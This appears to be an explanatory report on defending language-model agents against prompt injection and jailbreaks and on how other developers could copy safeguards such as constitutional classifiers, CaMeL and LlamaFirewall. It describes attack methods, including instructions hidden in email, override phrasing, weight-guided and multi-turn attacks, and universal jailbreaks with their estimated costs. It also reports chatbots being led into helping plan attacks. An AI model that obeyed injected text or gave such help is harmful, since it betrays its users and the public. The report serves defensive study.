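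In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested SecAlign on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model, using AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 user tasks and 949 test cases that each pair a task with an attacker's goal. SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in an agent was often the user's request.

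Chen and colleagues put about half of the injected instructions at the beginning instead. They also trained the model on its own answers rather than those of an outdated model. The new version, Meta-SecAlign, completed 84.5% of the tasks and let 1.9% of attacks succeed. The improvement over the undefended model is specific to this version of Llama, and the researchers could not fully explain it. The other three models they tested on AgentDojo each lost one or two percentage points of usefulness.

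Chen and colleagues then tried a much stronger attack that uses the model's weights to calculate what text to add. On a simpler test, it succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 98.1% against the undefended model. They say that prompt injection is not solved.

Developers have since used stronger automated attackers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one trained at large scale by self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other. OpenAI used this attacker on GPT-5.6, which the company now considers highly robust to prompt injection.

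Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are more cautious in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They think even human red-teaming may be nearing the limit of what it can find, especially on Gemini. Yet their improved automated attacker could still reliably trick models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. Its hidden instructions asked for random, harmless actions, so models couldn't rely on recognising malicious requests. On an ordinary test, a model can do well that way even if it hasn't learned to give an email less authority than its user.

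### Designing the agent

Even a low failure rate may not be good enough. If each email has a 2% chance of fooling an assistant and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore assume that someone will fool the model, and they restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In the simplest, the model chooses actions from a fixed list and never sees their results. This suits a customer service chatbot that only has to find the right page.

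A more flexible agent writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents. In another design, a separate model reads each document and can return only a yes or no. If the agent is collecting invoices, a malicious file can do little more than be wrongly counted as an invoice.

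CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines planning with a separation between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. For the request to read Bob's email, the program might be:

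```
email = get_latest_email()
answer = quarantined_model("What does the sender want?", email)
show_user(answer)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before anyone opens the email. The quarantined model then reads Bob's instruction to forward the inbox and may well try to follow it. But the program has no line that forwards anything, so the worst the quarantined model can do is give the user a wrong answer.

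The harder case is a task that requires sending mail, such as answering Bob's email using the user's private meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read both the email and the notes, and Bob has hidden an instruction in the email to copy the notes into the reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case and confirms that separating the two models is not enough, because the program sends the reply with the notes in it.

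CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. The reply draws on the notes, so it inherits their restrictions. Before the interpreter sends it, a policy (a small function that returns "allow" or "deny") checks the tags and blocks the message because Bob may not read the notes. The check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works whatever the quarantined model wrote, but it would also block a legitimate reply that revealed nothing confidential.

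Tags also protect the choice of recipient. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, and the address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it. A policy could then block the program from sending anything sensitive to that address.

Some information can still leak. If the program sends Bob one fixed message when the quarantined model answers yes and another when it answers no, neither message contains private data, but which one Bob receives may reveal some. CaMeL's strict mode is intended to prevent this by tagging such choices as well. Bob could also learn something from a blocked message if he could see its contents.

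*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The loss depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little, because the content of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. An agent that searches databases would lose more, since it could no longer check whether its results answer the question.

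*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against over-trusting defences that control an agent's actions, because their reported figures come from attacks chosen before the defence existed. It cites earlier work in which researchers attacked twelve defences that worked on the model's text. Published tests of most of them had shown almost no successful attacks, but attackers who knew how the defences worked beat most of them over 90% of the time. The warning seems fair for CaMeL's policies, which people have to write and can get wrong. It applies less to the basic separation, because no wording in Bob's email can add a line to a program that already exists.

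### Putting checks around the agent

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and add checks. Meta does this with LlamaFirewall, which it uses in its own products and has released as open-source software. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe two checks for prompt injection. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans incoming text for explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. (A third component looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.)

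PromptGuard would probably catch Bob's email if he told the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. A politely phrased request might get through, but AlignmentCheck could still detect that the assistant, asked to read one message, had started forwarding others.

Meta tested both checks on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. If either check flagged a successful attack, the researchers counted the attack as stopped. If either flagged a harmless run in which the agent had completed its task, they counted the task as failed.

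| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Using both checks stopped nine in ten of the attacks that had worked, but the agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks. AlignmentCheck caused most of this drop, and it adds a noticeable delay because a large model has to read the whole run.

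Chennabasappa and colleagues claim that the combination stops far more attacks than CaMeL with minimal loss of usefulness. The test doesn't support a strong version of that claim, because all the attacks were of one type and the runs were recordings, so no attacker could change tactics after being caught. PromptGuard's results also vary a lot between tests. It found 97.5% of English jailbreaks in Meta's private benchmark while flagging 1% of harmless inputs, but missed over 40% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo.

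Shi and colleagues at Google tested a filter that looks for statistically unusual text, and set it to flag 1% of harmless data. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because an attack written in natural language doesn't look unusual.

The simplest permission check is to ask the user before sending or deleting anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is reasonable for an email assistant on a computer, where the user can read a draft, but harder with a voice assistant. People who have to approve many actions get tired and approve bad ones. Even a careful user could miss private data that an attacker had encoded in invisible characters.

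### Who can copy each defence

Training requires access to the model's weights or to a service that can retrain it. Other frontier developers have this access for their own models, and anyone with enough hardware has it for an open-weight model. Meta-SecAlign took seven hours to train on eight high-end Nvidia processors, and its code and trained models are public. The method gave similar results on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which is good evidence that it can work on other developers' models. For the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI has released the IH-Challenge dataset, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes with public code for a version with five ranks. A company that rents a closed model usually can't apply these methods and has to rely on the provider.

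*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so a small company could build it around a rented model without any access to training. The company would still have to control the software that runs the agent, and it would need policies for its own tools, because an email policy doesn't cover who may approve a bank transfer.

LlamaFirewall is easier to add to an existing agent. Its PromptGuard component needs only the incoming text and can run on an ordinary processor. Its AlignmentCheck component needs a record of the agent's actions and works with a general model without special training. AlignmentCheck may be less accurate with a rented model if the provider hides the model's reasoning.

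Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with a system like CaMeL. Even trained defences depend partly on whoever builds the application. Meta-SecAlign requires the agent to put untrusted text in a part of the input reserved for it. If a developer pastes Bob's email into the user's message instead, the model will treat Bob's instructions as the user's.

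## What must be released before another developer can copy a defence?

Suppose a company runs a tutoring chatbot on an open-weight model and wants to copy Anthropic's filter for blocking help with chemical weapons. Anthropic could release the claim that the filter works, its design, the recipe for training it, the rules and data behind it, the trained classifier with its code, or its knowledge of how to run the system day to day. Each would save the company a different amount of work. Developers don't always release these in the same order. Anthropic published its rules for chemical weapons but kept the classifier private, while OpenAI has released a classifier without rules.

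### Claims, designs and recipes

If Anthropic had published only the headline results of *Constitutional Classifiers*, another developer would know that a filter can stop most automated jailbreak attempts without using too much compute. That might help its engineers get a budget, but they would still have to work out how to build the filter.

A published design would save other developers some false starts. They could skip Anthropic's separate classifiers for requests and answers and go straight to the exchange classifier, which reads both together. A company that had already copied the older design could switch fairly easily, because Anthropic found that its ordinary input classifier also worked on whole exchanges without special training.

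Even one sentence about a design can be useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes one sentence in which OpenAI describes its topic filter for biology. Another developer could build that filter quickly, since examples of biology are much easier to collect than examples of dangerous biology, though deciding which biology is dangerous would still be the hard part.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a two-step system for its R1 model in the supplement to its 2025 paper in *Nature*. A keyword list picks out conversations that may be risky, and a general model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews them using a prompt written for the purpose. The tutoring company could copy this without training a model, because DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight. But it would need keywords for its own languages and subjects, and a dangerous conversation that contains none of the keywords would never reach the reviewing model.

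*Constitutional Classifiers* comes closer to a full recipe. Its appendices contain the chemical weapons rules, the instructions that Anthropic puts around each conversation before the classifier reads it, and a list of easily missed tips for reproducing the results. Anthropic recommends, for example, starting from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not how to behave. A finished chatbot has already learned what to treat as harmful. That may include all talk of explosives, which makes it harder to train as a filter that should block only chemical weapons. Anthropic also warns that poor examples of attacks can make a classifier worse. It left its automated attacks out of the practical version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too similar to the harmful ones.

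Another team might take weeks to discover any of these things. But the recipe omits some details for security reasons, and it relies on resources that many companies lack. Anthropic's classifiers became more robust as it built them from larger Claude models. The recipe also needs a helpful-only model to write the harmful examples. Other frontier developers can presumably make one from their own models, but the tutoring company would have to find an open-weight model that would write them.

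### Rules and data

Rules are the easiest part to reuse because anyone can read and edit them. The harmful half of Anthropic's chemical weapons constitution fits on a page and leaves a lot to the judgement of the model that writes the examples. Other rulebooks are much more detailed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one on harassment that is more than 300 lines long. A language model reads the whole document each time it judges a conversation, and the researchers kept each rule because it settles a borderline case that the other rules don't. They also use the document to produce classification prompts, guidelines for human labellers, customer documentation and tests, so a company that received such a rulebook would have a start on those as well.

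A developer's published rules may differ from the ones it uses itself. OpenAI has released policies on teenagers' safety, which other developers can adapt, translate and extend. It says they draw on its internal experience but "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards. The tutoring company could use them as a first draft, but it couldn't claim to meet OpenAI's own standard.

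Publishing training data would save other developers more work than publishing rules, since the rules exist largely to produce the data. However, the data for a weapons filter include dangerous questions with full answers, so publishing them would do some of the harm that the filter is meant to prevent. Data for other defences can be much safer to share. For example, training models to rank instructions by their source doesn't require weapons recipes, so OpenAI could release its IH-Challenge dataset for that purpose.

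### Two attempts to rebuild Anthropic's filter

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) copied the design without the training. The researchers, from FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, put classifiers on the input and output of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Their best classifier was Gemma 2, a general 9-billion-parameter Google model prompted with a few worked examples. They tried three standard attacks on a set of unambiguously harmful requests, and none succeeded.

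This was a good result for a filter made from free parts, but McKenzie and colleagues had set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high. An attack designed for this kind of system then succeeded 71% of the time. They ran the attack only on their own pipelines, so it's hard to say how much weaker the copy is than the original.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, follows the recipe more closely. Astroware wrote a constitution of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and had language models generate about 1.2 million training examples from it in 46 languages. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intention, so that the classifier can't just learn to react to alarming words. Astroware calls HaloGuard the first open-weight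 implementation of Anthropic's approach.

Training was quick. The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, took eight hours on two high-end Nvidia processors, and the larger one, with 4 billion, took 31. Most of the difficulties were in the data. The language models typically refused to produce 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language, which left too many harmless examples relative to harmful ones. In an early build, translated harmless examples made up about two-thirds of the collection, and the classifier became worse at catching harmful requests in English. Astroware also used a model to check whether translations had kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations, so Astroware turned it off for that language and some others. Anthropic's recipe recommends translating examples but wouldn't have prepared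 a developer for these problems.

HaloGuard copies only part of the original, since it classifies requests but not answers. In Anthropic's own tests, though, the input classifier provided most of the protection. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The 4.3% can't be fairly compared with the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's latest system refuses, because HaloGuard covers far more kinds of harm and benchmarks contain many more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does.

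Astroware compared HaloGuard with other open classifiers but not with Anthropic's, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Its figures don't always agree. The larger model's false positive rate is 3.5% in the abstract but 4.7% in the results. Astroware also argues that most of the harmful prompts HaloGuard seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmark. This may be partly true, but Astroware checked the labels against its own constitution, the same standard it trained HaloGuard to apply.

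Anthropic's main claim was that people offered money for a universal jailbreak couldn't find one. Neither rebuild repeated that test. The rebuilds show that outsiders can make a working filter from what Anthropic published, but not that such a filter resists determined people as well as Anthropic's does.

### Ready-made classifiers

The tutoring company could skip all of this by downloading a trained classifier and putting it in front of its own model, whoever made that model. McKenzie and colleagues did this when they used a Google model to guard an Alibaba one.

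Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to judge requests and answers against a list of risks, set the model for this kind of release. Google followed with ShieldGemma, based on its Gemma models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so an adopter can decide how strict to be about doubtful cases. One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token as it is being written, so the tutoring company would not have to build its own streaming classifier.

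Open classifiers rank differently in different tests, so it is hard to tell which is best. Astroware scored them by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 86.2, Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9 and ShieldGemma came last with 70. But McKenzie and colleagues found ShieldGemma the most effective of the existing open classifiers against the strongest of their standard attacks.

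The tests measured different things. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted every classifier to refuse the same share of harmless requests and then attacked it. Astroware compared each classifier's verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, so a classifier built on a different definition of harm loses points even if it applies that definition perfectly. A company choosing a classifier would do better to test each one on its own traffic, against its own rules for what to block.

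A fixed list of risks may also be too coarse. According to Astroware, earlier open classifiers had roughly 9 to 14 categories, so a company concerned specifically with chemical weapons might have to accept or block a much broader subject. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a classifier that avoids this problem by letting the adopter write the policy. The model takes the policy and the text as input and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The adopter can change what the model blocks by editing the policy, without retraining. OpenAI released the weights for versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them commercially.

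This flexibility requires more computation, because even the smaller model is 25 times the size of HaloGuard's first model and has to write out its reasoning before answering. The adopter can turn the reasoning down to save time. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of several policies at once, against 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. The release is therefore most useful to a company that has rules but no labelled data. Such a company could also use the model to label examples and train a smaller, faster classifier on them.

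Only text passes through gpt-oss-safeguard, so a tutoring service that lets students upload photographs of their homework would need something else for the pictures.

### What has to be redone for each model and service

A probe, unlike a text classifier, has to be trained again for each model. Anthropic's experimental probe was trained on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, but its production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the probe there had to read that model's activations. The training examples can be reused because they are only text. Anthropic needed only a quarter of the examples it had prepared for its classifiers, and adding more didn't help. A developer with those examples and access to its own model's activations could probably train a new probe quickly. A company that pays to use a closed model normally has no such access, so it can't use a probe unless the provider runs it.

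The right threshold depends on who uses the service. Anthropic's practical 2025 filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder test. A school tutoring service might accept that filter as it is, but a service for research chemists would block a large share of legitimate questions.

Public data can give a developer a starting point for choosing thresholds. Anthropic chose its own partly by limiting refusals on WildChat, and any other developer could do the same. But two systems that Anthropic set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of its real traffic. Another service might instead refuse more people than it expected.

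The safest way to test a filter is a shadow deployment, in which it classifies real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic ran its production system this way for a month, starting in December 2025. A company that copied the filter would need a similar trial before using it to block traffic, and would need to check it again whenever its users changed.

### Running the defence

A good classifier can fail because of the software around it. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, a deployment fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A company that downloaded an exact copy of the classifier could make the same mistake. For this reason, Anthropic recommends attacking the whole deployment in tests.

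Somebody also has to deal with the users the filter blocks. Suppose the tutoring service handles a million exchanges a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 500. If users appeal a tenth of those refusals and each appeal takes five minutes to review, one employee can handle a day's appeals in about four hours. At a refusal rate of 1%, the same work would need about ten employees. Anthropic's two papers cover the filters but not how the company staffs reviews or handles appeals, so another developer would have to work that out itself.

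Developers can get some outside help with operations from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). It explains how to write a policy, how long to make it and how to connect the classifier's outputs to a working moderation system. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in 2025, and Maginative put its funding at $27 million. All four companies need moderation tools themselves, so they have a business interest in sharing the cost.

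ROOST opened a community for sharing safety models when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. In 2026 it added a classifier from the company Zentropi and released version 1.0 of Coop, its free software for child safety work. It has also published an account of how a small team at Kyodo uses Coop and a guide to choosing open safety models. With these tools, a small company might not have to pay a moderation vendor or build its own system, but it would still need people to make the decisions.

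The company would also need to check that its copy works. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free scanner in 2026 that runs ready-made attacks against a chatbot and reports how many succeed. The scanner includes 179 attacks contributed by the community and six from Mozilla's own bug bounty. Mozilla also sells an edition with nearly 500 attacks that it has not yet made public. The free scanner can find known weaknesses, but a good result is little evidence that the defence would stop newer attacks or attacks designed specifically against it.

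Agents need limits on their actions as well as filters on their text. In September 2026 Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which IT-Online describes as combining open-source software with a reference hardware design. The software, OpenShell, runs outside the model and restricts what an agent can do, whether the model is open or closed. Companies can extend it to Arm and Intel systems. The other main part, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate processor, where the agent can't see or interfere with it. Nvidia claims that it can stop an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to cross its boundary.

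Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 processors, so a company that wants the whole design has to buy Nvidia hardware. Nvidia says OpenShell works with minimal overhead on its own Vera chip. OpenShell is useful without either chip, but the adopter has to decide what each agent may do. For example, a tutoring agent that marks essays may need to read students' files, but it doesn't need to email them.

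| What a developer releases | What another developer can do with it | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a defence works | Justify paying for research | Find a design and build everything |
| Design, such as DeepSeek's two-step review | Avoid known dead ends and assemble a basic version from general models | Write rules, collect examples, train and test |
| Training recipe, such as *Constitutional Classifiers* | Build a similar classifier on its own model | Generate and clean the data, and fill in withheld details |
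| Rules, such as Anthropic's chemical weapons constitution | Edit them for its own service and generate examples, prompts and tests | Settle borderline cases and train or prompt a classifier |
| Training data | Train text classifiers, and probes for its own models | Add its own languages and harmless traffic |
| Trained text classifier and code, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard or HaloGuard | Put it in front of almost any model | Check that its categories fit, set thresholds and test it against attacks |
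| Classifier that reads a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | Change the rules without retraining | Write the policy and pay for slower checks |
| Trained probe | Study how it works, or use it on the identical model | Train a new probe for any other model |
| Thresholds | Use them as a first guess | Run a trial on its own traffic |
| Operating guides and tools, such as ROOST's, 0DIN's and Nvidia's | Set up reviews, test for known attacks and confine agents | Hire reviewers, handle appeals and decide what each agent may do |

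## What is gained when other developers copy good defences?

The main argument for letting competitors copy a defence is that Anthropic's filters would protect the public much better if other companies had equally good ones. If Claude refuses to help a man make a bomb, he can open Grok or Gemini in another browser tab and ask again, so Anthropic's filters may have delayed him by only a minute.

### Attackers can choose their provider

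Let $c_i$ be what an attacker has to spend, in money or time, to get past the safeguards on model $i$. Let $q_i$ be the model's capability and $k$ the capability that his task requires. If he can use any model he likes, the task costs him

$$C(k) = \min_{i\,:\,q_i \ge k} c_i$$

The effort an attacker needs depends on the least protected model among those capable enough to help. An old chatbot that answers every question doesn't reduce that effort if it knows too little chemistry, but a capable new model with weak safeguards makes misuse easier, whatever other companies have spent on their own safeguards.

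The formula assumes that the attacker knows which model is weakest, and many people presumably don't. Someone who only tries the assistant on his phone faces one company's safeguards, so an improvement at any company will stop a few people like him. An attacker who tries several services also gives each of them a chance to notice him. But organised groups can learn which models have weak safeguards and share that knowledge. In the podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave cited Cambridge research on the jihadist group Boko Haram. The group had used language models to develop explosives, and its cells trained each other to jailbreak the models.

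### How much the providers differ

FAR.AI tried to measure these costs for *AI Security Leaderboard*. In June and July 2026, it attacked Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The team started with 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against each model.

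The attacks carried 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests stated a harmful aim outright, and the rest were technical questions that FAR.AI considered dangerous whatever the reason for asking.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those too, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. It succeeded on a request if the answer complied, was relevant and covered at least half of a prepared list of harmful points.

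| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of random search per universal jailbreak | about $58 | about $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks. The real totals may be higher, because FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful answers that human reviewers found. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and fall short of the threshold. Missed answers probably don't explain the zeros, because reviewers found no successful jailbreaks when they read 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

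For Grok and Gemini, the cost is FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the other two, FAR.AI could only calculate a lower limit. After a thousand failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Both models have the same limit, so it doesn't show which is stronger.

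### What fixing the weakest model achieves

The lowest of these four costs is $58, and it would stay at $58 even if Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break. If only SpaceXAI fixed its model, Grok, attackers would move to Gemini and the lowest cost would rise to $278, still a trivial sum for someone planning a mass killing. It would pass $14,200 only if Google fixed Gemini as well.

Most of the benefit of copying a defence comes when the last weak company adopts it. This strengthens the case for every weak company to copy it, but it also lets each one say, fairly accurately, that fixing its own system would achieve little while another remains vulnerable.

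FAR.AI also estimated what a careful attacker would pay to find a first universal jailbreak in one particular domain. He tests each candidate on a few requests and checks only the promising ones thoroughly. Grok is the cheapest model to break in every domain where anything worked, so the minimum changes as follows:

| Domain | Minimum now | If only Grok were fixed | If Grok and Gemini were fixed |
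|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

These figures are a better guide than the averages to what one attacker would pay. They are higher because this attacker must confirm that his jailbreak is reliable, and because the calculation discounts near-copies of the same attack. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, which appears to be an average. The chemical and explosive figures are less certain, because the experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests disagreed more often about whether the requests in those domains had innocent uses.

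Biology is the exception, because no universal jailbreak worked there on any of the four models, so copying would have added nothing against these attacks. Grok reached that level only with Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks had included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. The newer model did no better in the other four domains.

Gleave explains that companies began with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for real users. Biology also has a clearer boundary between safe and dangerous questions. In chemistry, international treaties name the weapons, and the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps with a lot of ordinary industry. Even so, Google and SpaceXAI clearly know how to protect a model in at least one domain, so their weakness in the others is probably due partly to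 priorities, which a published paper may not change.

### What the figures leave out

FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. Attacks that adapt to a model's responses can be particularly effective against the strongest models, but FAR.AI left them out because they cost much more to run. When it calculated prices, it also assumed that the attacker already had FAR.AI's software. Its graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Gleave mentioned one study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but newer research from Anthropic found almost no such loss in recent models, so he doesn't think developers should rely on jailbreaking to make a model less accurate.

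A US government test suggests that the zeros mean less than they seem to. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They used two of the services to plan an attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

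The two results are compatible. The GAO's investigators needed material for only one plan and could change their approach after a refusal, while FAR.AI was looking for a method that would work on most of a domain. The investigators also used earlier models. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and got more refusals, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The GAO ran too few trials to rank the services, so its test can't show whether Claude was harder to break than Grok. But if a patient amateur can get a single plan from any of the services in a day, bringing every company up to Anthropic's level would protect less well against small projects than FAR.AI's prices imply.

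Anthropic objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. This objection also affects the weakest-provider argument, because if a search engine can supply a plan, the attacker doesn't need any of these models, and stronger safeguards on them won't stop him. The argument works best for tasks where advanced models give an attacker a lot of help that he couldn't easily get elsewhere.

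For larger projects, the gap between providers seems real. Gleave thinks a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in preventing long, detailed help with harmful requests, after a decade in adversarial robustness when he mostly believed attackers would always win. He reasons that the model has to understand the harmful goal and work towards it for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it.

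### What the weaker companies would have to copy

FAR.AI turned its tests into the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get it to give detailed help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI claims that a model which fails lacks state-of-the-art protection, because several frontier developers already use publicly described defences that would have stopped the attacks. It doesn't claim that passing makes a model secure.

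FAR.AI mostly recommends familiar defences to weaker companies: filters on requests and answers, probes, training on which instructions take priority, and tests that combine several attacks. It also recommends monitoring the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Gleave says that even when his team has jailbroken a model, they struggle to stop it from discussing the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. An attacker may make the model disguise its final answer in code, but has less control over how it reasons. If Gleave could have only one layer of defence, he would make the model reason first and have a monitor read the whole exchange.

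Some improvements may be simple to copy. The networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models with attacks that developed over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode turned off. Turning it on roughly halved the rate.

FAR.AI's claim that the methods are already public weakens the leaderboard as an argument for publishing more. Google DeepMind had published its own probes for cyberattack requests earlier in 2026, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in that domain. The leaderboard is good evidence that the public would gain if companies with weak defences adopted strong ones, but it doesn't show whether publication leads them to do so.

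### Open-weight models

The minimum also covers open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own hardware without filters or monitoring, leaving only the model's own refusals to overcome. Gleave says FAR.AI has tested every frontier open-weight release and never needed more than a few hours to break one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

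If GLM-5.2 is capable enough for a task, the attacker pays only to run it, and the $58 for Grok is irrelevant. Gleave accepts this, and expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Copied safeguards therefore help prevent misuse only for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do.

SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. This fits two broader estimates from 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber capabilities alone.

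These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much time a copied defence buys. Suppose open-weight models gain a dangerous capability $L$ months after the best closed model. A company with weak safeguards gains it after $a$ months, and gets its copied defence working $d$ months later. If every other closed model is well protected, the copied defence keeps the capability from attackers for

$$L - a - d$$

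months, or for no time at all if the result is negative. With a lag of four months, a company one month behind the leader would buy three months if its defence was ready at launch, and one month if the defence took two months longer. With a lag of seven months, it would buy six months or four. A company that started from nothing at launch and needed the usual year would finish long after open-weight models had caught up.

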